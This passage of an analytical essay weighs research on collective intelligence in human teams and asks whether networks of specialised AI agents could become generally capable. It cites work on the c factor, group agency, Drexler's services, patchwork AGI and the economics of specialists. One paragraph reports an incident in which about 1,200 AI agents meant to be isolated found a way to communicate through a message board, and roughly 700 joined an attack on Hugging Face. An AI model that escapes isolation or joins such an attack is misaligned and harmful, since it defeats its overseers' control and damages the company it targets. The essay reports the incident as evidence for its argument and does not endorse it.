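If *c* is real, it is a single number that describes a group. One could rank groups by it, as one ranks people by *g*, without assuming that any member has the ability it measures. But *c* does not measure how much a group gains by working together. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats research on *c* and research on that gain, called synergy, as separate traditions. Suppose every group scored ten points lower on every task than its best member would have scored alone. Subtracting the same ten points from every group does not change the correlations between tasks, so *c* could be just as strong in groups that do worse than their best members. Evidence for *c* is therefore not evidence for The Conversation's claim that groups can outperform "even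 their most capable members".

### Disagreement about *c*

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence for *c*, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The factor again accounted for about 44% of the variation. How members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition.

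Woolley was a co-author, and all 22 studies were the team's own. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, note that about half of them were unpublished and that the analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. By late 2019, Woolley and her co-authors had found the factor in every sample they had tested, while other teams had tested seven samples and reproduced it only partly or not at all. This difference is a reason to give less weight to the number of successful studies, though it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, because the teams used different tasks.

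Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. Data from the first study illustrate their point. The table lists each task's correlation with *c* and the square of that correlation, which is the share of variation that *c* accounts for.

| Task | Correlation with *c* | Share of variation |
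|---|---|---|
| Visual matrix puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

The last column averages 43%, the figure Woolley and colleagues reported. Their *c* predicts a group's performance well at puzzles and typing but poorly at brainstorming. The typing score alone correlated at 0.44 with success at draughts, not far below the 0.52 for *c*.

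Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups had barely tried. Suppose that scores on different tasks are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but that one group in ten makes little effort and scores 2 points lower on everything. Those groups alone create a correlation of 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26, between any two tasks, which is close to the observed value. The same members also do every task, so their individual abilities can make a group's scores rise or fall together even if the way they interact has no effect.

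Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support either explanation, but agreed that the measures needed improvement. It is also debatable whether low effort should count as an error. A group that gives up easily on five tasks will probably give up on the sixth, so low effort may be part of why *c* is useful for prediction. The World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) reports Credé's wider view that leadership, communication and decision-making affect teams separately and no single factor can represent them all.

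Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accept that groups differ in general performance but attribute the differences to the members. In their three studies, with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of these differences, and neither the number of women nor the sharing of speaking turns had the predicted effect. In the studies by Woolley and colleagues, members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.15 with general group performance, so it accounted for about 2% of the differences.

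The choice of tasks may explain much of this gap. Bates and Gupta used tasks that resemble ordinary intelligence tests, such as matrix puzzles and finding missing letters, in which one clever member can supply the answer. Typing a long text together or dividing up a shopping trip depends more on coordination. Sample size matters too. Woolley's first study found a correlation of 0.19 between average intelligence and *c* in 40 groups, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.47, so the study was too small to show that members' intelligence is unimportant.

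Later work is inconclusive. A meta-analysis by Rowe and others found that performance on separate group tasks had an average correlation of 0.26 with *c* and only 0.06 with members' average intelligence. The 0.06 came from just five samples, and older meta-analyses of group performance had found a correlation of about 0.28 for average intelligence. In a later study of 29 student groups, published in 2024, Rowe and colleagues found that two factors fitted the data better than one, and that individual and group measures predicted marks on group assignments about equally well. They also cite a review that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several for open-ended ones.

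Some of the original researchers now favour a more complex, hierarchical model, with factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*). Their dataset has the same numbers of studies, groups and people as the 2021 analysis. The evidence supports *c* as a modest regularity in certain sets of tasks, but is much weaker for a general ability comparable to *g*. The finding that interaction affects results does not depend on *c*. A group can fail because one person talks over everyone else, even if its scores on different tasks do not share a single factor.

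### Whether diversity can beat ability

If a group's performance depends on how its members fit together, the best team might not consist of the best individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page supported this idea with a simulation and a theorem in "Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers" (2004).

The simulation placed 2,000 possible solutions around a circle and gave each a random value up to 100. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checked the solutions that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a better one, and stopped when none of its steps led to an improvement. Each team member started where the previous one had stopped, and the team continued until nobody could improve the result. In one version, teams of the ten best solvers averaged about 92.6, while teams of ten random solvers averaged about 94.5.

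The random teams won because their members got stuck in different places. Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 100, 90, 60 and 50. Solver X gets stuck only at 90, while solver Y gets stuck at 60 and 50. X is better alone, but two copies of X still get stuck at 90. X and Y together always reach 100, because each can continue from where the other stops.

The theorem requires that all solvers agree on which solutions are better and never accept a worse one. It also assumes that no solver can always find the best solution alone, but that for every imperfect solution, someone in the population can improve on it. Under some further technical conditions, a random team will almost certainly beat a team of the best individuals if both teams are large enough and come from a large enough pool.

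In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that this result was trivial. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the same solver. For example, if a pool of 1,000 individuals contains ten equally common types of solver, about 100 individuals belong to the best type. A team of the best 30 is therefore 30 copies of one solver and does no better than a single copy. A random team of 30 has only about a 4% chance of missing any given type. The theorem therefore compares a team that has almost every type of solver with a team that has only one type. Thompson also found a gap in the statement of the theorem and argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

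Daniel Singer replied in 2019 with simulations in which the advantage came from the diversity of a team's methods, not from the randomness of its selection. But in the same year Patrick Grim, Singer and others showed that the result depends on the kind of problem. On Hong and Page's circle, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so a solver that does well on one circle has no particular advantage on the next. Real expertise usually carries over from one problem to similar ones. When Grim and colleagues made the values of neighbouring solutions more alike, so that skill could carry over, teams of the best solvers often won.

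Thompson's criticism greatly weakens the theorem as support for the general claim that diversity beats ability. The example with X and Y still holds, because it needs only two people with different weaknesses. A real team resembles them only if someone can recognise an improvement and someone on the team can make it. Ten people who have never studied calculus will probably all get stuck at the same point in a calculus problem, however different they are in other ways.

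### Whether the group itself is intelligent

A team can perform better than its members without being a thinker in its own right. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations do have beliefs and goals of their own. Their argument starts from a voting problem. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if demand is high and the factory can deliver.

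| | Is demand high? | Can the factory deliver? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting procedure will sometimes produce inconsistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, treats all members equally and treats all questions alike. A company that wants a coherent policy therefore has to give up one of these requirements. It might vote only on the two conditions and let the results determine the decision. It would then launch the product, although two of its three directors think it should not.

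List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement on a question can differ from what most of its members think. A company can act on such a judgement, defend it and take responsibility for it, so they count the company as an agent. They don't believe in a mysterious group mind, because everything the company does still depends on what its members do.

The philosopher Robert Rupert objects, in a series of papers from 2005 onwards, that individual minds already explain such cases. The launch follows from three directors' opinions and a voting rule, and he would say that adding a belief held by the company explains nothing more. The same argument applies to Hutchins's ship, because the sailors do the seeing, speaking and writing, and the rest is instruments and charts. Even the routine that nobody planned arose from individual sailors adjusting to one another.

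List and Pettit reply that a complete account of the individuals can miss what stays the same when those individuals change. If a director had been ill and a replacement had cast different votes, the company might still have launched the product for the same reasons. A company's policies are a better guide to what it will do over ten years than the beliefs of its current directors. Georg Theiner and others added in 2010 that a group's abilities can depend on how it is organised. If rearranging the same people changes what the group can do, their separate abilities can't fully explain the group's. Rupert can accept this and still deny that the group has mental states, because an account of the individuals can include who talks to whom.

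Critics often reply that Rupert's reasoning would also eliminate individual minds, because neurons already explain what a person does. Rupert answers that successful theories in psychology require individuals to have beliefs and memories, while research on groups rarely needs mental states beyond those of the members. This is a reasonable view of the research so far, but it makes whether groups have minds depend on how useful theories of group minds turn out to be.

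The dispute matters less for whether groups are intelligent than for whether they have minds. If intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals by using information, a navigation team has some whether or not it has beliefs, so Rupert's objection does not count against it. The team's intelligence is more general the more kinds of goals it can achieve. The navy trained Hutchins's team to find a ship's position, and most organisations are similarly specialised, although they can hire people to do other things.

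## How specialised AI agents could add up to a general system

An organisation can widen its range by hiring people with skills it lacks. Some AI researchers think a network of software agents could similarly add specialists, and cover so many fields that it becomes generally capable before any single AI system does. The idea is older than language models, and one of its best-known early versions was about the parts of a single mind.

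### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wanted to explain intelligence without assuming that the parts of a mind are intelligent, since those parts would then need explaining too. He proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to need any thought. *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) quotes his claim that these agents produce true intelligence when joined "in certain very special ways".

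Minsky's example was a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder switches on other agents that choose a place to start, add a block and decide when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds a block relies on others to find the block, pick it up and put it in place. Builder only turns other agents on and off, but together with all the agents it controls, it can build a tower.

Minsky also thought that children often advance by managing old skills in a new way. Many five-year-olds believe there is more water after an adult pours it from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one. On Minsky's account, the child can already judge height and width, and remembers that nobody added any water. The child still lacks a manager that sets aside height and width when they conflict and relies on the memory instead.

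Most of Minsky's book describes particular arrangements of simple agents, and he did not claim that any crowd of them becomes intelligent. Nobody has built a working mind from these arrangements. Ananthaswamy gives the example of termites a few millimetres long that build nests six or seven metres high. The colony is far better at building than its members, but that doesn't make it good at anything outside termite life.

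### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler applied a similar idea to the AI industry in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. People usually want AI for a particular job, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit. Drexler called a system that does such a job a service. It delivers a result within limits on time and resources, and needs no plans of its own beyond that. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, such services eventually cover every task people want done, at or above human level, though none of them is a general agent.

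No fixed list of services could cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet, so Drexler included services that develop new services. Building an AI system is itself a series of tasks, such as collecting data, choosing a design, training and testing. If a new disease appears in wheat, for example, development services could produce a program that recognises it from photographs. The system as a whole can therefore handle a growing range of tasks even though each service stays limited.

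Drexler's model separates learning from doing the work, which go together in people. A doctor who learns to recognise a disease also treats patients who have it. In the model, one set of services does the learning and another does the work, and the finished wheat program need not learn anything more. The model depends on development also dividing into limited tasks. Development includes understanding what the farmer needs and judging whether the new program provides it. If only a generally capable system can do that for every kind of customer, the model still needs a general agent for development.

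### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite Drexler as a forerunner of their patchwork AGI hypothesis. Their premise is that AI skills are uneven, so a model may solve a postgraduate problem and then get an easy one wrong. If agents have different weaknesses, a network that sends each task to a suitable agent will have fewer weaknesses than any of its members.

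Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report on a company. Agent A, the orchestrator, instructs Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then writes a summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent in it can.

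The process begins with agents that specialise because developers train them on different data, give them different tools and write different scaffolds for them. A scaffold that takes an agent through the steps of a legal review will improve its reviews, but may make it worse at other work.

Agent A then has to discover that Agent C exists and can read filings, and delegate the work with enough background for C to do it properly. If no agent can do a task, A has to decompose it. For example, no agent may specialise in "analyse this company", so A might break out a narrower task that one does specialise in, such as "find the net income in these filings". Finally, A has to recombine the results. If C reports revenue in thousands of dollars and D reads the figures as millions, the report will be wrong even if both did their own jobs well.

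Agents can find one another and delegate tasks more easily when they share a standard for communicating. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a common way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents describe themselves and pass tasks to one another. Connecting every pair among 100 agents could take 4,950 custom links without a standard, but only one adapter per agent with one. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

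Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Holos*, use Agent2Agent in a platform meant to host millions of agents. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its identity, its provider and what it can do. The platform finds and indexes these cards, so nobody has to add agents by hand. Because a card only describes an agent, customers need other evidence that the agent does its work well. Nie and colleagues therefore add a market with records of past results, hoping that good agents will get more work.

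A patchwork AGI might not need a central orchestrator, because agents could buy skills from one another, much as people in Hayek's tin market coordinate without a planner. General capability could also emerge suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network in which a better orchestrator finds combinations of the same agents that earlier orchestrators missed. Testing each agent beforehand would have given little warning.

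People could supply some of the missing skills, but this makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a company whose staff use computers can already do a great many things. Tomašev and colleagues say that a mixed network would still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. If people choose the objectives and fix whatever goes wrong, the network's generality may come from them.

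### Whether specialists are cheaper

Tomašev and colleagues think economics favours a patchwork of specialised agents. For most tasks, they argue, the best general model costs more than its extra quality is worth, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. Demand for these cheaper, specialised agents then creates demand for ways to find and combine them. In this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in an economy that can arise without anyone setting out to build it.

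A specialist agent has to save enough money to cover the cost of building, connecting and checking it. Suppose those costs come to $9,000 a year, and processing an invoice costs $1 with a general model and 10 cents with the specialist. The specialist saves 90 cents an invoice, so it pays for itself above 10,000 invoices a year. If it also makes one more mistake per hundred invoices than the general model, and each mistake costs $50 to fix, the saving falls to 40 cents an invoice and the break-even point rises to 22,500 invoices a year.

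Falling prices can favour general models over specialists. If both prices in the original example drop to a quarter, the specialist saves only 22.5 cents an invoice and needs 40,000 invoices to cover the same fixed cost. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to thirteen each year since 2023. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if the best models become much cheaper, but a slight saving covers a specialist's fixed cost only if it has a lot of work to do. The outcome depends on whether the cost of creating and connecting specialists falls as fast as the price of general models.

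The cost and trouble of using agents may fall quickly, because shared protocols make agents easier to connect and platforms such as Holos create them automatically. Tomašev and colleagues add that businesses usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, as they did with electricity. The researchers expect the network of agents to stay sparse while agents are expensive and troublesome to use, and to grow very rapidly if the cost and trouble approach zero.

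Even then, the market would mostly produce specialists for common tasks. Millions of people need invoices processed, but very few need a letter in an old dialect translated and checked against a parish register. A general system has to handle many such rare requests, and a business would probably send them to a general model because there is too little demand for each one to cover the cost of a specialist. The economic argument is therefore good evidence that specialists will be common, but weaker evidence that they will replace general models. Genewein and colleagues also expect strong demand for the best models in contests such as cyber-defence, where a cheaper model may lose to a better one.

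### A mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a system of specialised agents can learn far more efficiently than a single model. They begin with what they call the "Average Trap". Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *θ*, and its error is *θ*² on task A and (*θ* − 10)² on task B. A specialist for task A with *θ* = 0 and a specialist for task B with *θ* = 10 both have zero error. For a single model that gives both tasks equal weight, the best value of *θ* is 5, with an error of 25 on each task.

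The single model can also avoid errors if it has two adjustable parameters and can tell which task it is facing, because it can then use one parameter for each task. A large language model has billions of parameters and can usually tell a request for a poem from a request for a proof. The argument assumes that each task has its own best setting of the parameters, and that moving away from it in any direction increases the error. In a large network, many settings may do equally well on one task, and some of them may also be best for another.

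Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are more complicated than they assume, but argue that the penalty remains wherever tasks pull the parameters in conflicting directions. Researchers who train one network on several tasks have long known that one task can interfere with another. However, the next step of the argument assumes a model large enough to fit all its training examples perfectly, and the parameters of such a model already suit every task in its training data.

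This next step concerns how much data a learner needs. An input's dimension is roughly how many independent quantities it takes to describe it. Liao and colleagues give the single model an error of about *N*^(−1/*D*) after *N* examples, where *D* is the dimension of all the tasks taken together. They assume that each task occupies a separate region with a much smaller dimension, *d*. With *K* specialists, the error is about

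*K* × *N*^(−1/*d*).

Suppose there are five tasks with two dimensions each, so *D* is 10. To reach an error of 0.1, the single model needs ten billion (10^10) examples. The five specialists need 2,500 between them, because 5/√2,500 is 0.1.

The specialists' huge advantage comes from requiring the single model to learn the whole ten-dimensional space, including combinations of features that never occur. By assumption, all the real inputs lie in the five small regions. A single program that answers each question by consulting the most similar examples it has seen would mostly compare inputs within the same region, so it would need roughly as many examples as the specialists. The tasks are easy to learn because of their structure, which one model can exploit as well as several can.

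The proof also treats the tasks as nearly unrelated. Liao and colleagues call this the best case and say the specialists' advantage shrinks as tasks overlap. A single model can then use what it learns on one task to help with another, while separate agents may each have to learn the same thing. The strong correlations between benchmark scores are compatible with such overlap but don't prove it.

The system also needs a router to choose the right specialist. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the router introduces almost no error. Liao and colleagues then relax this assumption and find that a neural-network router's error rate grows with the square root of *K*/*N*, where *N* is now the number of examples used to train the router. Quadrupling the number of agents would double the error rate, unless the router's training data also quadrupled. They conclude that there is a best number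 of agents, beyond which routing errors outweigh the benefits of specialisation.

Routing also happens inside some single models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many subnetworks. Liao and colleagues accept that such models fit the simplest version of their theory, but argue that networks of agents are more flexible because their members can use tools, work through many steps and pass results along complicated paths. But their simplest proof shows at most that dividing up work is useful, and a company could divide up work inside one model.

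Errors also compound in longer chains of agents. If a chain needs all ten of its agents to succeed, and each does so 95% of the time, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. Liao and colleagues recommend checks after long chains and before critical decisions, so that early errors do not spread. They blame many failures of current multi-agent systems on poor design. That may be true, but their theory is hard to test if every failure counts against a particular system's design and never against the general approach.

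Nie et al. and Liao et al. also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. But a network of agents as a whole is also a method of solving problems, so the theorem limits it as much as it limits a single model.

### Human expertise as an archipelago

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that human skills are not very unified, so a collection of specialists need not have unified skills to count as intelligent. He is responding to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example was the inverse square law, a single idea that physicists apply to gravity, electricity and sound. They contrasted it with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

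Kilov cites a 1980 experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had earlier read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army and attacking along several roads. When they read the story as part of a separate memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another experiment, people were told to use the story as a hint, and all of them found the solution.

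He also reports that skill at one surgical operation transfers poorly even to similar ones. Radiologists, who search medical images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, expert players had more trouble adapting than beginners did. Kilov concludes that experts usually rely on a large store of patterns from their own field. He argues that if we call that intelligence in people, we should also accept a system of millions of specialised modules, which he calls an "archipelago of experts", as generally intelligent.

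This is a good argument against requiring AGI to find elegant principles behind everything it does, because most people would fail that test. It is less convincing as an account of general intelligence. A surgeon's skill may be narrow, but the surgeon can also drive, comfort a child and learn to keep accounts. Kilov's evidence is about how well people transfer skills they already have, but much of a person's generality comes from the ability to learn new ones. An archipelago with a fixed set of islands would lack that ability, however many islands it had. Drexler's services that develop new services would help to provide it.

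The tumour experiment also supports the patchwork hypothesis in one respect. People could use the story about the general once someone pointed it out, but they had trouble recognising on their own that it was relevant. A good system of discovery could help agents by pointing out what is relevant.

### Intelligence in the scaffold

Bratton and colleagues go further than Tomašev and colleagues and question whether even a single agent is one thing. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it temporarily combines models, memories and tools. Bratton and colleagues' September 2026 essay compares AI's development with the evolution of multicellular life and human culture, in which separate individuals formed larger wholes. They expect the intelligence of agent networks to lie in the scaffold's rules,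 procedures and feedback, and claim that a good scaffold often lets a group of models outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

On this account, performance does not depend directly on whether a person, a program or a group fills a role. This resembles Minsky's view of Builder, whose usefulness depends on the agents it controls. But who or what fills the role still matters if the job is hard enough. An excellent hospital procedure will not enable someone with no medical training to perform an operation. Similarly, a scaffold can greatly improve a model's results, but the model's own ability still matters.

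The comparison with multicellular life suggests that agents can specialise even if they share the same underlying design. Nearly all the cells in a person's body carry the same genes, but liver cells and nerve cells use different parts of them. Similarly, many current specialised AI agents are copies of one general model, or of a few, with different instructions and tools.

In Holos, every agent starts from the same template, which includes tools for handling files and running commands. The platform then gives it a language model, a written persona, more tools and its own memory. One agent might be a "Senior Analyst" whose persona includes a concern for privacy and who produces charts for financial reports. The language models range from small ones to some of the best available, so the agents are not all equally capable. But instructing a model to behave like a senior analyst does not remove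 its other abilities, such as writing a poem.

In the financial report example, no agent can complete the report alone because only Agent B can search, only Agent C can read documents and only Agent D can run code. But if all four agents are copies of one model, a single copy with all three tools might do every step itself. The group's extra ability would then come from how the developer distributed the tools. The patchwork hypothesis requires that none of the agents be general alone, and an agent that fails because it lacks a tool or a password may still have the intelligence to use one.

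Copies can still be useful in a group. They can work at the same time, and each can read a different part of a document collection that is too long for one model to read at once. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies may be easier to coordinate because they are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies are more likely to share the same weaknesses, like the identical solvers in Hong and Page's model of teams, so they may gain less from working together.

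Ananthaswamy cites a report by METR and Redwood Research on a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate through a message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had planned this collaboration, which supports the claim that a network can form without a designer. But each agent ran on one of the most advanced models, so the incident doesn't show that limited agents can become general by communicating. Ananthaswamy also leaves open whether a single agent could have carried out the attack.

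### The case for one general agent

The main rival forecast is that one unified system will become general first. The writer Gwern Branwen made an influential argument for part of it in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". In his sense, a tool gives advice and leaves the action to a person, while an agent acts on its own. Agents have a commercial advantage where speed matters, as in trading, where a program that waits for human approval will usually lose to one that doesn't.

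Gwern also argued that the ability to act makes a system better at thinking. A system acts when it chooses which data to examine, which experiment to run or when to stop calculating, and it can learn to make these choices by trial and error. A program that chooses its own practice problems may learn faster than one that receives them in a fixed order. If so, even developers who only want good answers have a reason to build agents.

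This is a stronger objection to Drexler's limited services than to patchwork AGI, whose members are already agents. To conclude that one agent will beat many, we also need a reason for one system to make all the choices. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, came closer to providing one in his 2019 comments on Drexler's report. He thought services might dominate for a time but expected more general agents to outcompete them eventually. A general agent can apply what it learns in one task to others and keep track of a long-term plan. In a company, for example, decisions about prices, hiring and product design affect one another for years. If these decisions were divided among services that each finish one job and stop, the services could miss those effects.

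The history of language software since 2019 favours the unified view. Developers used to build separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions. A single large language model can now do all three, because training on a very broad collection of text taught it many skills at once. Part of Drexler's account still holds, since a customer can use a general model for one limited task at a time. But he expected that developing many services separately would be a practical way to reach broad competence, and for language, training one broad model proved more practical.

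Progress in single agents has also made one premise of the patchwork paper out of date. Tomašev and colleagues argued that agents could not yet complete long tasks, because most models had a time horizon below three hours on software work. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A revised version from May 2026 kept this figure. That month METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

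Longer horizons reduce the need to divide a project among agents just because one agent cannot keep going. They don't show that a single model is general, since the tasks are mostly about software and a model may fail half of them. METR also tests models with tools and a scaffold, so Bratton and colleagues could attribute part of each result to the surrounding system. The premise that models have uneven skills has held up better than the three-hour figure.

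Genewein and colleagues list other recent achievements by AI systems. One project converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another used groups of agents to propose new uses for existing drugs and compare their hypotheses in a tournament. These examples show that AI systems can now do large projects, but not how much of the success came from better models and how much from dividing the work.

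Their report also puts collectives at a later stage than Tomašev and colleagues do. It treats large groups of agents as one possible route from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and AI that improves AI. On that account, a general agent comes first, and many copies of it then form something more capable. Under the patchwork hypothesis, a group becomes general while its members are still limited. Matija Franklin co-wrote both papers, and one can consistently take both possibilities seriously.

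In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas's later essay with Bratton and Manyika suggests that AGI may instead arrive through societies of agents. Both positions could be true if a single model provides most of the ability and a society of agents provides the rest, but that is a weaker claim than saying that general capability arises from specialists.

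The current evidence favours such a mixture. Companies already have strong general models and good reasons to surround them with cheaper models, tools and extra copies. If the central model becomes able to do most human cognitive tasks by itself, the surrounding network will have made an already general system more capable. The patchwork hypothesis, as its proponents define it, will be correct only if the network reaches that level before a single model does. The faster single models improve, the less time there is for that to happen.

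## Why a collection of limited agents may not be generally capable

A network of limited agents might never become generally capable. The five main reasons for doubt concern the range of the agents' skills, who directs the work, how the agents pool what they know, how intelligent each one is, and whether they learn. As a standard for general intelligence, we can use the description in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) of common sense and "an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across a wide range of domains.

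### Coverage

A collection of specialists can do the tasks its members can do, but general intelligence also means coping with tasks nobody anticipated. Adding specialists only extends the list of tasks the collection can do, so on this argument, adding more never produces generality.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a calculator, which contains many efficient methods for arithmetic but cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. The paper remarks that gifted mathematicians usually calculate rather poorly but have a talent for analogy. The early history of AI supports the same point. Bostrom describes programs that proved theorems, solved first-year calculus problems or moved simulated blocks, but whose methods were often hard to extend to a wider variety of problems. A computer that ran all of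 these programs would have had several skills but no way to handle an unfamiliar request.

The mathematical case for specialists doesn't rebut this argument, because Liao and colleagues assume that the number of tasks is fixed and that every input belongs to one of them. No specialist is right for an input outside these tasks, but the router sends it to one anyway. They calculate that such mistakes do more harm as agents become more specialised, since an expert in one task ignores most of the information that another task requires.

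The best reply is that an unlisted task may be a new combination of listed ones. Suppose a historian wants a timeline from a box of Portuguese letters. No single agent does that job, but one translates, another extracts dates and a third sorts them. The historian needs only one combination that works, and a hundred skills can form 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 ordered triples, though most of these are useless.

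If the letters are in a script nobody can read, no combination of the existing skills will help, and the collective needs a new specialist. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute allows for this by including services that develop new services, both narrow and broad. The argument about coverage doesn't apply to a collective that can do this, because its list of skills isn't fixed. But something still has to find the useful triple among nearly a million, or notice that there isn't one and work out what the new specialist should do.

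### Orchestration

Suppose hospital admissions for asthma double in one district, and the city council asks why. Someone has to decide to investigate traffic, pollen, damp housing and changes in how doctors record the diagnosis, and then judge whether the explanation is convincing. An agent that could do this for any question would need to understand a very wide range of subjects. A critic can therefore conclude that the orchestrator must already be general and that the specialists are merely its tools.

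This goes slightly too far, because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Few people can factorise 8,633 in their heads, but most can check on paper that it equals 89 × 97. A film director can choose between two pieces of music without being able to compose either. Similarly, an orchestrator might have broad judgement but depend on specialists for most of the work. Even so, broad judgement is a large part of general intelligence, so a system with such an orchestrator is not a patchwork of limited agents.

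A more radical reply is that nobody has to divide the task. Prices coordinate the users of tin in Hayek's example. Ants leave chemical traces that guide other ants, and the colony collects food efficiently without a plan. Evolution produced eyes by variation and selection. Kilov thinks much human creativity works in a similar way. He cites research in which scientists and artists produce many ideas, with little ability to predict which will succeed, and then keep the few that do. A scientist's most influential paper is about equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. If experts search partly blindly, a collective may also manage without a planner.

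How well this works depends on the cost of checking results. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each attempt costs one cent. If each check also costs one cent, a success costs $20 on average. If each check is a $500 laboratory test, a success costs about $500,000. A planner who could raise the success rate to one in twenty would save less than $20 in the first case and about $490,000 in the second.

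Unreliable checks are a further problem. Suppose one answer in a thousand is good, and a check passes every good answer but also 1% of bad ones. Out of a thousand answers, the good one and about ten bad ones will pass, so only about one in eleven accepted answers will be good.

Quick, reliable checks are not always enough either. Bostrom gives the example of a program that tries every combination to find a proof in a logical system with five axioms and one rule. A five-line proof requires at most 3,125 attempts, but a fifty-line proof may require about 9 × 10^34. A billion agents that each tried a billion combinations a second would need nearly three billion years to try them all. To find the proof sooner, at least one agent must understand the problem well enough to ignore most of the combinations.

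The case for trial and error without a planner is therefore strongest for short programs that come with tests, for games, and for goods whose buyers can quickly tell whether they are satisfied. It is much weaker for the council's question, because a wrong explanation of the asthma cases might look right for years. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to keep an important role in a mature economy of agents, mainly in "orchestration and verification". If they are right, people would still supply much of that economy's general intelligence.

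### Integration

Some problems are hard to divide among agents because no agent's share of the evidence points to the right answer. Suppose four agents have to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A has four advantages and supplier B has two, all equally important. Every agent knows both of B's advantages but only one of A's, and each knows a different one. All four therefore vote for B, although a single agent that knew all six facts would choose A. A critic can argue that a group of agents will fail at such problems because each agent shares its conclusion but not the facts that would change the others' minds.

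The agents could send one another facts instead of votes. Li and colleagues built puzzles that require this. One post asks how many points a basketball player scored in four years, and comments from different agents reveal that she plays 40 games a year and scores 21 points a game. An agent that reads the post and all the comments only has to multiply to get 3,360. In practice, most posts got no reply.

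The four agents don't need to gather all the facts in one place. The first can pass on a count of one advantage for A, the second can raise it to two, and the last will arrive at four without knowing what the other three advantages are. This works because each advantage counts separately. But suppose one agent knows that A's discount applies only to orders above 10,000 units, and another knows that the warehouse holds 4,000. Neither fact reveals a problem on its own. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs, and if the facts are split evenly among ten agents, there are only 450 pairs in which one agent knows both facts.

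Communication complexity, a branch of computer science that Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies how much separate parties must tell one another to solve a problem. Two agents with one enormous file each can check whether the files are identical by comparing short fingerprints, with a tiny risk of error. But if each has a list of customers and they want to know whether any customer is on both, the amount they must exchange in the worst case grows in proportion to the length of the lists.

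Software agents have an advantage over people here because they can exchange data very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues also note that a coordinating agent can deal with every other agent directly. One agent could copy the other's list and have all the relevant facts in one place, as the critic said it must, but it might not be able to use so many.

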